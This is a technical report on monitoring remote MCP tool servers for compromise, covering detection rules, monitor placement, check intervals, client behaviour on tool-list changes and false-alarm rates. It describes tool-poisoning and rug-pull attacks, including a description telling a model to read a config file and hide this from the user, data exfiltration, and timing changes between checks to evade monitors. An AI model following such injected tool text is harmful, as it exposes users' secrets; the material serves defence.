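Mooney's guide gives detection rules for such logs. Besides rising error rates, the rules flag a sudden increase in calls to a rarely used tool, passwords or keys in a result, and sensitive tools running for new users or at odd hours. They also flag characters such as `;` and `&&` in inputs, which attackers use to add their own commands. Mooney recommends combining signals, since a burst of calls followed by unusual inputs is stronger evidence than either alone, but doesn't report how many attacks the rules catch or how many false alarms they raise.

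These rules work best for an organisation that runs its own servers and can decide what to log. Operators of third-party servers choose the format and level of detail of their own logs. If the AI application connects from its provider's cloud, as Claude does, the user also depends on the provider for a record of the calls.

Full logs of inputs and results can contain private messages and passwords, so an organisation may prefer to keep only tool names, times and sizes. But leaving out the text greatly weakens detection, judging by Zavrak's score of 0.64 without it.

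The server's operator can use a much more direct baseline. *Enterprise-Grade Security for the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (Narajala and Habler, 2025) recommends recording each tool's normal network connections, data access and use of computing resources, and monitoring the server's program files for unauthorised changes. `get_forecast` should contact only the National Weather Service and perhaps a few other known addresses. If it began sending data to an unknown machine, Example Weather could see the connection in its network logs, even though its customers would still receive normal forecasts.

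A customer could find such a connection only by running the software, which they can't do with a remote server. *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (2026) shows how useful running the software can be. Its tool flagged all nine deliberately vulnerable laboratory servers when it ran them, but only two when it read their code, partly because it couldn't properly read JavaScript.

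The operator's logs help when the attacker is an outsider, but if the operator is the attacker, nobody else may ever see them. The customer can still check activity logs for the accounts the server had access to, because other companies often keep those logs. A hosted email tool server that secretly copied messages might leave a trace at the customer's email provider, and the use of a stolen GitHub token might leave one in GitHub's logs.

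## Where must the monitor sit to act in time?

A customer of Example Weather can't install anything on the company's machines, but can place a monitor on the path between the agent and the server. Its position determines what it can observe and whether it can stop a call or only report it afterwards.

| Position | Can observe | Misses | Can it block? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the client | The tool list the model will read, every input and result, the user's approvals | The same server's traffic with other applications | Yes, before the model reads a definition or the call leaves |
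| In a gateway | The same messages, for every client that connects through it | The user's approvals, most local servers, any client that bypasses it | Yes |
| In the organisation's DNS and outgoing-traffic controls | Hostnames, IP addresses, amount and timing of traffic | Encrypted tool lists, inputs and results | Only a whole address |
| In an outside service that polls many servers | DNS answers in several countries, certificate logs, registry entries, public tool lists | The user's own calls, and lists that require the user's login | No |

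A check inside the client can be very fast. Ameur and colleagues built a small proxy beside the client that hides a changed tool from the model and refuses calls to it. The proxy added 0.47 milliseconds to a call and 1.1 milliseconds to a fetch of the tool list. Deciding whether a changed definition was acceptable usually took 22 milliseconds, but 10.5 seconds in the worst case, and the proxy held back calls in the meantime. The prototype handled one local server at a time. The main drawback of checking in the client is that every AI application needs its own check, so a company that uses three applications depends on three vendors.

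trackr.live's *Detecting MCP Rug Pulls When an Approved Tool Rewrites Its Own Description*, a practitioner's blog post, points out that Claude Desktop, Cursor and VS Code's agent don't write the full tool list anywhere a company's security logs can pick it up. A single gateway can record it for all three. The gateway has to open each message, because the headers that let it route and count calls, described by Model Context Protocol (2026), don't contain the tool definitions. But a server that runs as a process on a developer's laptop normally sends nothing through the gateway.

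Many companies already have DNS and firewall controls, so these are easy to add. They could stop the weather server's hostname from resolving to an unfamiliar network. But according to Anthropic's *What is MCP?*, Claude's remote connectors always connect from Anthropic's cloud, so the controls don't apply to them. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, connects from the user's machine to servers configured there, so the controls do work for those connections.

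A company can still put its own gateway in front of a Claude connector by entering the gateway's address as the endpoint. If the gateway is on a private network, the company has to let Anthropic's IP addresses through its firewall.

An outside monitoring service can't block anything itself, but it can share the result of one lookup of `weather.example.com` with thousands of customers. It is well suited to the slow work of searching certificate logs and comparing DNS answers from different countries. Its warnings help in time only if a client or gateway acts on them automatically.

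### How many calls get through before an alarm?

Suppose a monitor checks the server at regular intervals of length *T*, and a compromise is equally likely to happen at any moment between two checks. The mean delay before the next check is then *T*/2, and the longest is *T*.

An agent that makes 120 calls an hour makes one every 30 seconds. The number of calls exposed is then:

| Interval between checks | Mean delay | Calls exposed on average | Calls exposed at most |
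|---|---|---|---|
| One day | 12 hours | 1,440 | 2,880 |
| One hour | 30 minutes | 60 | 120 |
| Five minutes | 2.5 minutes | 5 | 10 |

These figures assume that the change is visible, lasts until the next check, and that somebody acts on the alarm at once. If a person takes 20 minutes to respond, another 40 calls go through. The average rises to 100 calls for hourly checks and 45 for five-minute checks, so checking twelve times as often cuts the exposure by only about half. At that point, an automatic block would reduce the exposure more than a shorter interval would.

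If the monitor's requests are recognisable and regular, the owner of a hostile server can also make a change just after one check and undo it before the next. This gives them the full interval between checks, instead of the half they would get on average by making the change at a random time. Varying the interval makes this harder.

Every call must pass an inline check before it goes out. The check can therefore stop the first call after a visible change, which matters because a single call can expose a token. It also has to be quick. Comparing a DNS answer or a hash takes little time, but testing behaviour can take hundreds of queries. Chen and colleagues tried a version that stops as soon as the evidence is clear. It needed an average of 8 queries, instead of 512, to reject local tools that falsified all their values. Even eight extra requests before every call would be a lot for a forecast,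 so such tests make more sense on a schedule or before a call that could do serious damage.

### The gap between check and use

A monitor may approve one DNS answer or tool list for a remote tool server while the agent uses another. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem.

Suppose the monitor looks up `weather.example.com` and gets the approved address, 192.0.2.1. Two seconds later the client does its own lookup through a different resolver and gets 203.0.113.50, the hijacker's machine. The call goes there even though the monitor's answer was correct when it arrived. The monitor can also raise an alarm over a new address while the client is still using the old one.

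Tool lists have a similar gap. tianpan.co's *The MCP Tool List Grew Mid-Session and Your Agent Called a Tool* explains that a `tools/call` request contains the name of a tool but no reference to the list the client found it in. The server could have replaced the tool's definition after the client fetched that list. A model can also guess the name of a tool that the client has never been shown, because names such as `create_issue` are common, and the server will run the tool if it exists.

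*Mind the Gap* (2025) deals with a related weakness, in which an agent checks something with one tool and then acts on it with another. Its remedy is to fuse the two tools into a single operation so that nothing can happen between them. A client or gateway can come close to this by doing the check and the call together:

1. Look up the hostname once and compare the answer with the stored records.
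2. Connect to exactly that IP address, without a second lookup, and check the certificate against the hostname.
3. Fetch the tool list over the same connection and compare it with the approved one.
4. Refuse any tool name that isn't on the approved list, then send the call over the same connection.
5. Check the result before the model reads it.

The order of the steps matters because, on a server that requires a login, the request for the tool list normally carries the user's token. A client that starts with step 3 could therefore give the token to a hijacker while checking whether the server has been hijacked. Some servers avoid this with a mixed arrangement, described in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Developer mode*, in which the client can list the tools without a token and needs one only for some calls.

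If a notice that the tool list has changed arrives while the agent is working, a post on tianpan.co recommends holding the next call until the client has the new list. The post also suggests adding a fingerprint of the list to each call, so that the server can reject calls based on an old version. The protocol doesn't require fingerprints yet, and they would help only with honest servers, since a hostile one could accept any fingerprint.

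Using one connection for everything closes the DNS gap almost completely. It closes less of the tool-list gap, because a load balancer behind the address can send the two requests to different machines, one of which may be running new code. An attacker who controls the server can also return the approved list and then run something else.

### What clients do when a tool list changes

Most clients researchers have examined accept the new list without asking. Ameur and colleagues surveyed eight products on 30 September 2026. They built a server whose file-reading tool changed mid-session. The tool kept its name and description but lost a restriction on which files it could read and gained an input called `webhookUrl`, a web address to which it could send data. After the server announced the change, the researchers made a call that only the new definition allowed.

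| Product | After the change | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Official TypeScript and Python kits | No comparison; the new call goes through | Test and source code |
| Vercel AI SDK | Silent by default; an optional check reports "changed" | Test and source code |
| VS Code 1.139.1 | Approval depends on the tool's name, so it survives | Source code |
| Claude Code 2.1.285 | Fetches the new list; permission rules match tool names | Documentation |
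| Claude Desktop, Cursor | Couldn't be determined | Documentation |
| mcp-scan 0.4.2 | No warning, since it compares only descriptions | Test and source code |

None of the six products whose behaviour the researchers could determine prompted for a new approval. They also report that mcp-scan version 0.4.6 removed pinning, although Snyk's documentation still lists hash-based detection as a feature of mcp-scan's successor.

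The software kits leave approval to the developers who build applications with them. *When Neither Side Confirms* (2026) found that 12 of 16 kits offer an approval option or a hook where a developer can add one, but every kit examined has approval off by default.

Some clients have ignored change notices. According to the blog post *tools/listChanged Is a Bug, Not a Feature*, Claude Code did so until version 2.1.0, and users had to reconnect by hand to get new tools. The post's author offered the same fix to Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, but its maintainers closed the submission in February 2026 because they accept code only by invitation. In the Cursor forum thread *MCP*, a user reports that Cursor's command-line version also ignores notices until the session restarts. These developers regard ignoring notices as a bug because it stops honest servers from adding tools during a session.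 It also delays newly poisoned text from reaching the model, but the next session will load that text without asking anyone.

According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code now fetches the new tool list when a change notice arrives and keeps the old one if the fetch fails. On the newest protocol revision, if the stream that carries these notices keeps closing, as it often does with some kinds of hosting, Claude Code reopens it five times in an hour and then waits about six hours. A change could go unnoticed for that long unless the user reconnects.

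Codex can remember an approval for the rest of a session. According to *MCP Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary* (2026), it stores the approval under the server, the connector and the tool's name. If the tool's definition changed but its name stayed the same, the approval would presumably still apply until the session ended.

ChatGPT is much stricter in company workspaces, which the survey did not cover. OpenAI's *Connecting custom MCP servers in ChatGPT* says that ChatGPT stores a "frozen" snapshot of the tools and their inputs when an administrator approves a server. Later changes have no effect until an administrator reviews them. ChatGPT shows how each changed tool differs from the old version, and leaves new tools switched off. This stops a poisoned description from reaching the model, but the owner can still change the code, and a hijacker can still answer at the approved address.

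The model itself is sometimes a last line of defence. *I built a security scanner that attacks you* tested three assistants with a purpose-built local tool server, whose report tool changed its description after three normal calls. The new description told the model to read a configuration file and hide this from the user. Claude Desktop and Cursor warned the user. Cline displayed the new description without a warning, but its model didn't follow the instruction. None of the three showed what had changed or asked for a new approval. When the developer instead hid the theft in a tool's code and told each assistant to use that tool, all three ran it, and the tool silently sent out the file's contents. This was one person's test with one attack text, so it doesn't show how often the warnings would appear.

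### One permission, two files

A client's approval prompt may grant more access than the user intends. OX Security, which surveyed the hostnames of listed servers, tested this with Claude Code running Haiku 3.5, an old and fairly small model. Muncaster reports that a malicious server first requested access to a harmless file, and the user approved with "always allow". The server then requested a sensitive file, such as `.env`, where developers often keep passwords and API keys, and got it without another prompt.

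According to OX's summary, Anthropic replied that this is the documented behaviour once a user has granted "always allow". It added that the model's ability to spot malicious content is a "best-effort heuristic, not a security boundary".

Anthropic is right that the software's behaviour matched the button's label, but a user who has just looked at one harmless file can't know which files "always" will include. A newer model might have refused the second request, but Anthropic itself says nobody should rely on that. Monitoring the tool list wouldn't have helped either, because the attack didn't need to change it.

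A better permission would cover the input as well as the tool, for example "always allow, in this folder". The proxy by Ameur and colleagues can enforce such a rule because it checks the values in each call before forwarding the call.

### What should happen after an alarm?

Microsoft, describing how it runs tool servers internally, recommends a graded response instead of a single off switch. The grades below are our own, with examples from the weather server:

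| Response | When to use it | Cost if the alarm is false |
|---|---|---|
| Log the change | A new IP address at the same network operator | Almost none |
| Ask for approval again | A reworded description of `get_forecast` | A minute of somebody's time |
| Suspend the tool | A new `callback_url` input, or instructions to the model in a forecast | One tool is missing until a specialist has looked |
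| Block the server | New name servers followed by a new certificate | All its tools are missing |
| Revoke its tokens | Signs that a token reached the wrong machine | Users have to sign in again |

When a tool server moves to a hostname on a different domain, *Same Name, Different Server* recommends asking the user for consent again. The client should send nothing to the new host until the user agrees.

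trackr.live suggests using the server's version number to sort changed descriptions. If the version has gone up, the change goes to a queue for approval, and if it hasn't, the system alerts a person at once. This should save time with honest servers, but the owner states the version number and can raise it along with a poisoned description. The client should therefore withhold the tool in both cases.

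When a user removes a remote server from Claude Code, the program deletes its own copies of the tokens but doesn't cancel them at the authorization server, so a thief's copies may still work. In its documentation, Anthropic tells users to run `claude mcp logout` before removing the server, which cancels the tokens if the authorization server supports it. If the authorization server is also on the hijacked domain, the request may go to the hijacker, and the user has to cancel the access another way. It is also best to block the remote server before revoking any tokens, because the client might otherwise get a new one and send it to the same machine.

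### Block on doubt, or keep working?

Most alarms leave some doubt, and pausing an uncompromised server does some harm. Let *p* be the probability that the alarm is real, *L* the loss if the agent keeps using a compromised server during the investigation, and *c* the loss from pausing the server for that time. Pausing is worthwhile when *pL* > *c*, or equivalently when *p* > *c*/*L*.

Suppose pausing the weather server costs $2 and a compromise would cost $100. Pausing then makes sense only if the alarm has more than a 2% chance of being real. For a server that can read and send a company's email, pausing might cost $50 and a compromise $50,000, which puts the threshold at 0.1%. An alarm with a 1% chance of being real should pause the email server but not the weather server.

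Asking a person becomes more burdensome with every false alarm. Ameur and colleagues warn that even their own rule, which asks less often, invites "rubber-stamping", in which people approve requests without reading them.

A partial block can be less disruptive than a full pause. Microsoft's version stops destructive actions but allows reads, then lifts the restriction automatically once a reviewer approves the change. Microsoft describes some of this as a goal and publishes no figures on how well it works. The approach suits a changed definition better than a changed address, because even a read sends the user's inputs and token to whatever machine is answering. The client should also have its own list of which tools only read, rather than rely on the server's labels. Codex relies on those labels when it blocks every tool labelled destructive.

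A little evidence suggests that blocking need not disrupt the agent's work. In Chen and colleagues' experiment with replaced tools, their check refused 102 calls without lowering the agent's task score. But that score also didn't reflect the wrong values, so it may be too crude to show any disruption from the refusals.

How a client reports a block also affects how soon someone deals with it. In a ChatGPT workspace, a call can fail because the live tool no longer matches the approved snapshot. According to OpenAI, the error message doesn't suggest an update, and ChatGPT doesn't notify the administrators, although only they can approve one. A tool could therefore stay broken after a legitimate update, or a malicious update could go uninvestigated, until a user complains.

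## How many alarms would be false?

Whether to pause a server after an alarm depends on the monitor's precision, the share of its alarms that are real compromises. Precision depends on how often uncompromised servers change in ways that look suspicious and how often attackers take over servers. Researchers have counted some of the harmless changes, but nobody seems to have measured how often takeovers happen.

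### What 8,900 servers changed

The largest count comes from *Same Name, Different Server*, a census of the official registry as of August 2026. The registry listed 21,643 servers, whose owners had published 72,606 versions of their entries since September 2025. More than half had only one version, so there was nothing to compare. The other 8,900 provided the 37,160 pairs of versions mentioned earlier.

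Of these 8,900 servers, 51.1% changed their description, packages or endpoints at least once. The table shows the most common changes, and a server can appear in several rows.

| What changed | Servers | Share of the 8,900 |
|---|---|---|
| Description | 3,242 | 36.4% |
| Package added | 991 | 11.1% |
| Endpoint added | 924 | 10.4% |
| Package removed | 840 | 9.4% |
| Endpoint removed | 586 | 6.6% |
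| Endpoint moved to another host | 370 | 4.2% |

The census counts a change as silent if the entry's identifiers stay the same while its meaning or destination changes. It found at least one silent change at 40.6% of the servers. Most of these servers had only rewritten a description.

The 370 servers that moved their endpoint to another host matter most here, because the protocol doesn't notify existing clients of such a move. According to the census, most of the moves were presumably routine migrations, but registry data can't distinguish a migration from a takeover. A few very active publishers have little effect on the 4.2% figure. One server had 1,159 versions, but counting at most 20 changes per server altered the figure by less than 0.05 percentage points.

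Among servers that changed at all, the median time to the first change was 0 days, and three-quarters had changed within a week. Many of these early changes were probably developers correcting a new listing, and a user who approved the server three months later would never have noticed them. The census concludes that a typical user's review was out of date on the day of installation, but that is true only for someone who installs a server on its first day.

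The census also scanned the source code of 14,353 servers for weaknesses. Servers with a silent change had 2.96 times the odds of a high-severity finding, such as accepting connections without a login. This is a correlation, and careless maintenance could explain both the changes and the weaknesses. In a manual check of 294 of the scanner's findings, only 56% were real. A silent change is therefore a reason to look at a server's code, but it is very weak evidence that someone has taken the server over.

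The registry holds no tool definitions and the census contacted no live servers, so the census would have missed any change to a server's DNS records, tool list or code unless the owner also published a new registry version.

### The workload from 200 servers

The 370 servers moved their endpoints 441 times in total. Over about eleven months, 8,900 servers add up to at most 97,900 server-months, so there were at least 0.45 moves per 100 servers a month (441 / 97,900). A company that watched 200 such servers would get about one of these alarms a month.

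The true rate for remote servers could be several times higher, because few of the servers had been in the registry for the full eleven months. Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, counted only 3,510 entries at the end of April. Also, only 35.9% of the version records in the census listed a remote endpoint, and a server without one has no endpoint to move. But the calculation leaves out servers with a single version, which had never changed anything, and including them would lower the rate.

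*Remote MCP Endpoints After the Stateless Revision* provides a small check. It followed 1,000 remote servers from the registry between 24 October and 24 November 2026. Of the 991 entries still in the registry afterwards, six (0.6 per 100) had listed a new URL. This estimate is similar in size but rough, because three of the six belonged to one publisher and another had only added a parameter to its URL.

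Other signals would create far more work. Bharti compared hashes of each entry across 120 snapshots of the registry over 89 days. On a median day, 1.47% of the entries changed, often only in their version number. Near the end of the period, the descriptions of about 2 in 1,000 entries changed each day.

| What raises an alarm | Alarms a month from 200 servers |
|---|---|
| The registry entry points to a new host | 1 or more |
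| The registry description changes | About 12 |
| The answers to test queries change | About 35 |
| Anything in the registry entry changes | About 90 |

The figure for test queries is scaled up from the eleven-week experiment by Chen and colleagues, in which seven tools changed. It is the least certain number in the table, because hosted servers that receive regular updates would probably change more often than the fixed versions in that experiment.

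Detectors that judge every call can raise even more false alarms. In a breakdown by type of attack, Rostamzadeh and colleagues report false-positive rates of 1.0% to 2.8% for their SHIELD monitor, lower than the 7.7% mentioned earlier. Even at 1%, an agent that makes 120 calls an hour would set off more than one false alarm an hour.

### A few servers cause most of the noise

The ninety changes a month would come from only about 24 of the 200 servers, because Bharti measured that 11.9% of servers changed within 30 days. If each server had an independent 1.47% chance of changing every day, that share would be 1 − (1 − 0.0147)^30, or about 36%, which is 72 servers.

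The calculation fails because the same servers change repeatedly. The most active 5% produced 61% of all changes, while three-quarters of the servers never changed during the 89 days. A company could avoid many false alarms by reviewing its busiest servers once a week instead of after every change, but an attacker who took over one of those servers might go unnoticed for a week.

New servers also change more often than old ones. Bharti followed one group of new entries and found 20.2 changes per 1,000 server-days in their first week but 6.9 by their tenth. A company that waits about ten weeks before approving a new server should get fewer alarms from it.

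### Live tool lists and IP addresses

No published study seems to give a monthly rate of change for live tool lists, the number that someone who pins tool definitions would most want. One obstacle is that outside researchers can't read the tool list of a server that requires a login unless they have an account on it. Sohail (2026), in *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem*, reached 76 remote servers and found that 63 required a login.

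The closest available evidence is *MCPEvol-Bench*, which studied downloadable servers rather than hosted ones. By the latest version, developers had modified 32.5% of the original tools and removed another 22.1%, so more than half of the tools approved at the start would eventually have raised an alarm. The study doesn't report how many tools changed each month, and hosted servers may change at a different rate.

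The same study tested 1,869 remote endpoints every week for twelve weeks. The share that worked fell from 72.7% to 52.0%, so if a monitor raised an alarm whenever a server stopped responding, most of the alarms would be for abandoned or broken projects. A monitor can instead wait for the server to return and then check whether it has changed. Bharti found 778 cases in which a registry entry vanished and came back, and the entry had changed in only 43 of them.

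IP addresses have a similar gap. Several studies have measured how often ordinary websites change address, but none of them covers tool servers:

- *Assessing the Privacy Benefits of Domain Name Encryption* (2019) examined 2.6 million domains and found two main groups, those that changed address frequently and those that didn't change at all. Popular sites were more likely to rotate.
- *Domain Name Encryption Is Not Enough* (2021) reports that 79% of websites' main domains kept the same addresses throughout the study, while 17% changed often.
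- *Decoupling DNS Update Timing from TTL Values* (2024) looked up domains every five minutes for a month. Among domains that changed address more than once a month, it found a few changes that a commercial DNS history service had missed.

If tool servers resemble websites, almost none of them would change address at close to the average rate. A monitor would work better if it first tracked each server for a few weeks to establish whether its address normally changes.

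Comparing network operators instead should remove most of these alarms, but it misses a hijacker who uses the same operator as the victim. Such misses could be common, since Sohail found 65 of the 76 servers on Cloudflare's network, probably because Smithery hosted 56 of them.

### Why most alarms would be false

Bayes' rule combines the rate of takeovers with the rate of false alarms. Let *t* be the probability that someone takes over a given server in a given month, *d* the share of takeovers that raise an alarm, and *f* the share of uncompromised servers that raise one in a month. The precision is then:

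precision = *td* / (*td* + (1 − *t*)*f*)

We assume that there is one takeover per 10,000 server-months and that the monitor catches 90% of takeovers. For the false-alarm rate, we use the 0.45% from the registry, although the rate for a live monitor could be quite different.

In 10,000 server-months, the monitor would raise an average of 0.9 true alarms and about 45 false ones. Its precision would be 0.9 / 45.9, or about 2%. A company with 200 servers would reach 10,000 server-months in just over four years. In that time, its staff would investigate about 45 legitimate moves, and one takeover would occur on average.

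The next table changes one assumption at a time:

| Takeovers per 10,000 server-months | Takeovers caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 0.45% | 67% |
| 10 | 90% | 0.45% | 17% |
| 1 | 90% | 0.45% | 2% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 0.45% | 0.2% |
| 1 | 100% | 0.45% | 2.2% |
| 1 | 90% | 0.045% | 17% |

Catching every takeover barely improves precision, but cutting false alarms to a tenth improves it as much as a tenfold increase in attacks would. Security researchers use the term base-rate fallacy for the mistake of ignoring how rare attacks are. According to *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), Axelsson showed that even a very accurate detector produces too many false alarms when real attacks are rare.

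The share of false alarms depends heavily on how often servers are taken over, and the evidence hardly narrows that rate down. Akiwate and colleagues found 41 hijacks among 22 million domains, which works out at roughly one per 27 million domain-months. At that rate, practically every alarm would be false. But their total was a lower bound, and tool servers that hold access tokens may be more attractive targets than the average domain.

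*Same Name, Different Server* scanned the code of 14,353 servers and found no poisoned tool definitions. It puts the upper limit on the share of servers with such definitions at 0.027%. The real limit is higher, because the scanner recovered tool definitions from only 4,238 repositories and would miss cleverly worded instructions. An owner could also keep the poisoned text out of the public code and add it only to the live server.

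An alarm with a precision of 2% can still be useful. Pausing the weather server in the earlier example breaks even at about that precision. Pausing the email server, with its threshold of 0.1%, would make sense in every row of the table.

### What people do with false alarms

Staff who have seen forty legitimate moves may approve the forty-first without checking it. This is alert fatigue, and even one alarm a month can cause it if that alarm arrives among thousands of others. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026) cites measurements from one security operations centre, a team that reviews an organisation's alarms. The centre received between 24,000 and 134,000 alarms a day, of which 0.01% came from real attacks. Another 49% correctly detected the activity they were meant to detect, but that activity had a legitimate business reason.

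The usual response to a false alarm is to add an exclusion, which tells a detection rule to ignore a known harmless case. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran studied nine years of changes to Sigma, a public collection of detection rules. Maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and withdrew them only 304 times. The researchers estimate that 86.7% of exclusions were still in force three years later.

Some exclusions are also easy to exploit. An attacker with no special rights could have bypassed 64.1% of those that named a file path by choosing the right filename. Ignoring any move to Cloudflare would be a similar mistake for a tool server, because a hijacker can open an account there. A safer exclusion would name one server and one new address, and would expire after a few weeks.

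### Does combining signals help?

A monitor can rank alarms by what else has happened, instead of ignoring some of them. *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* (Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues, 2026) reports the first systematic test of this approach. The test used eight sets of alarms from computer networks. All eight included simulated attacks, but only one included real everyday activity, and none involved tool servers.

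The method scored each alarm on five properties: its severity, the number of alarms around it, the number of different kinds among them, how rare its own kind was, and whether it recurred on a regular schedule. On average, the combined score had a 92% chance of ranking a random real alarm above a random false one. With severity alone, the chance was 72%.

Variety, the number of different kinds of alarm on the same machine within about an hour, was the best single property at 87%. Rarity did no better than guessing, which is a reason to be wary of monitors that treat anything new as suspicious.

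In the dataset with the lowest share of real alarms, 44 of 9,186 were real. The top-ranked tenth contained 43 of the 44, so a team could have skipped the other nine-tenths and missed only one real alarm. But even in that top tenth, fewer than 5% of the alarms were real.

The method is also less accurate when it has to score an alarm immediately. When Uetz and colleagues used only the alarms before the one being scored, the average fell from 92% to 75%. The best version also used later alarms, which they say means a delay of half the time window, for example 30 minutes. An agent that makes 120 calls an hour would make 60 calls in that time.

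### Why a migration defeats the combination

Variety among the alarms is useful because a harmless change usually sets off many alarms of only one or two kinds, while an attack with several steps sets off more kinds. A harmless move to a new hosting company is an exception because it sets off several kinds together, as the weather server's move did.

Suppose the alarm in the Bayes calculation goes off when a server moves to a new network operator. In 10,000 server-months, it goes off for 0.9 takeovers and 45 legitimate moves. Now suppose the monitor also requires a new certificate on the same day, which we assume appears in 90% of takeovers.

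Most honest moves also pass this test, because the new host usually needs a certificate of its own. If 90% of the 45 honest moves bring a new certificate, 40.5 of them pass, along with 0.81 takeovers, and precision stays at 2%. The test would work much better if new certificates had nothing to do with moves. A server that renews its certificate every 60 days has a 1 in 60 chance of getting a new one on any given day, so only 45 / 60 = 0.75 honest moves would pass, and precision would rise to 52%.

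| What the monitor requires besides the move | Takeovers that pass | Honest moves that pass | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.9 | 45 | 2% |
| New certificate, wrongly treated as unrelated to the move | 0.81 | 0.75 | 52% |
| New certificate, if 90% of honest moves bring one | 0.81 | 40.5 | 2% |
| New name servers, if 50% of takeovers and 2% of honest moves bring them | 0.45 | 0.9 | 33% |

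The percentages for certificates and name servers are assumptions too. Name servers again best separate takeovers from legitimate moves, but requiring new ones would miss half of the takeovers that the simpler alarm catches. It is better to handle alarms with new name servers first than to ignore the others. An attacker can also change the name servers three days before the IP address, so a monitor with a one-day window would not detect the two changes together.

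Non-malicious causes can also affect many servers at once. *Remote MCP Endpoints After the Stateless Revision* found in its November check that 85 of the 1,000 endpoints had become unreachable since October, 47 of them because of a TLS failure at a single host. A monitor should report those 47 failures as one event. It shouldn't dismiss the event just because many servers are involved, since the token that GitGuardian found at Smithery could have given an attacker access to thousands of servers at once.

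### Grading and announcing changes

Grading means software reads changed descriptions and sends only the worrying ones to a person. *SkillGate* (2026) tested scanners on 1,500 harmless skill files, which contain instructions for coding agents and so resemble tool descriptions. ClawVet wrongly flagged 50.4% of them, SkillScanner 17.4%, and the study's own system 1.13%.

With the 12 description changes a month in the workload table, those rates would produce between six false alarms a month and about one every seven months. But a detector can have a low false-alarm rate because it flags very little, in which case it may also miss attacks. A version of SkillScanner that used a language model flagged only 0.73% of the harmless files, but it missed 82% of the malicious ones.

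Advance announcements could remove many false alarms about address changes. If honest owners announced 80% of their moves, the false alarms in the Bayes example would fall from 45 to 9, and the precision would rise from 2% to about 9%. No study seems to have measured how many owners of tool servers announce their moves.

The monitor should accept only the exact address that the owner announced. Otherwise, an attacker could wait for a maintenance window to redirect the server. The announcement also has to come through a channel that someone who hijacks the domain doesn't control, such as a message signed with a key that the owner shared when the user approved the server. These checks don't protect against an owner who turns hostile, because that owner can announce the change too.

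## Which compromises leave no signal, and what could cover them?

Some attacks change nothing that a customer's monitor could detect. The table lists the main ways an approved server can turn hostile and the signals each could produce. "Possible" means the signal depends on how the attacker uses the access. The entries are judgements based on the cases and experiments described so far, not measurements.

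| Attack route | Address and DNS | Tool list | Behaviour | Could leave no signal? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner rewrites a tool's description | No | Yes | Possible | No | The new text affects the model only if the client receives it |
| Owner changes only the code | No | No | Possible | Yes | The server can copy its inputs and still answer correctly |
| Intruder takes over the hosting account | No | Possible | Possible | Yes | The intruder can replace the program without moving it |
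| Stranger registers the lapsed domain | Yes | Possible | Possible | No | The public registration date changes |
| Intruder edits the DNS records | Yes | Possible | Possible | Only if brief | The records have to change, but a short hijack can fall between two checks |
| Intruder changes the registry entry | Yes | Possible | Possible | No | The new hostname differs from the approved one |
| Operator installs a malicious library | No | Possible | Possible | Yes | The library arrives in a routine update at the same address |
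| Intruder steals tokens through a flaw | No | No | Possible | Yes | The thief can use them elsewhere while the server works normally, as at Mittwald |
| Server is hostile when first approved | No | No | No | Yes | The monitor stores the hostile version as its baseline |
| Operator attacks selected customers | No | Possible | Possible | Yes | Everyone else gets honest service, and so may the victim as far as they can tell |
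| A data source behind the server is compromised | No | No | Possible | Yes | An honest server passes on plausible false data |

### New code behind the same tool list

In a staged test, Ameur and colleagues changed what a tool did without changing its input schema. They tried four policies for asking the user for approval again: never, after every schema change, only after changes that break old calls, and only when the schema allows something new. The harmful action went through under all four. The agent was a script that obeyed every injected instruction, so the test measured the client's checks, not how a real model would respond.

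The researchers also proved that a series of silent approvals under their own rule can't add up to wider permissions. The proof covers a tool's real effects only if the server never does more than a call's inputs permit, and hidden new code breaks that assumption.

OX Security points out in The Hacker News that a remote server can run code that differs entirely from its public repository, so reading the public code can't rule out a compromise.

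### Correct answers and copied data

A server that copies its inputs, as postmark-mcp did, can still return the right answer every time. Even a monitor on the same machine can miss the copying, as *Signed, Sealed, Leaked* (Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues, 2026) shows with a local tool that reads text from scanned documents. The tool had a valid publisher signature but leaked confidential documents inside requests to a service it was allowed to use.

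MCPGuard-Dynamic, a defence from Meta that can restrict which addresses a tool contacts, missed the leak in every trial. It did block a direct transfer to an unlisted address when its network controls were on. In a further test of 91 generated variants of the attack, a list of permitted addresses stopped all 71 that sent data to an attacker's own host and none of the 20 that sent it to a permitted host.

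A customer can't see a remote server's outgoing connections but could plant a decoy, such as an email address that appears only in data sent to that server. If mail arrives at that address, the data has probably leaked. This method wouldn't detect a thief who never writes to the address.

### Hostile from the start

Pinning can't help if the version the user approved was already malicious. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* describes how such servers get into public registries. Some have names that resemble a well-known server's. In other cases, an owner accidentally publishes an access token in a configuration example, which lets a stranger alter a previously safe server.

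The study's scanner, MCPInspect, checks servers before a user connects to them. It flagged 18 servers with suspicious tool descriptions and 833 with exploitable flaws in their code. Scanning a remote server's tool list before approval takes little effort and is worthwhile, but the scanner can't read the server's code, so a hostile server with harmless-looking descriptions would pass.

### Attacks on selected customers

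When a server requires a login, its operator knows which customer is calling, so a hostile operator can run altered code for one company and the ordinary code for everyone else.

Suppose an operator has 1,000 customers, 20 of which are test accounts belonging to a monitoring service. If the operator picks one victim at random, the chance of choosing a test account is 2%. An operator who wants a particular company's data won't pick at random, so the chance is then close to zero.

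The victim's own client can better detect poisoned text, because the text has to pass through the client to reach the model. If only the server's code differs, the victim would have to compare results with another customer. That comparison would fail if the operator only copied the inputs, because the results would still match.

### One pinned server, 15 sets of dependencies

An operator can also lose control of a server's code without noticing. *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the security company Corelight measured how easily this could happen with servers on its own machines.

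An administrator's workstation in Corelight's lab ran several local tool servers, each set to an exact release. Over five weeks, one of these servers ran with 15 different sets of dependencies (the libraries a program needs), even though its version number and settings stayed the same. Of its 69 packages, 23 changed version, including the cryptography library and the MCP software kit.

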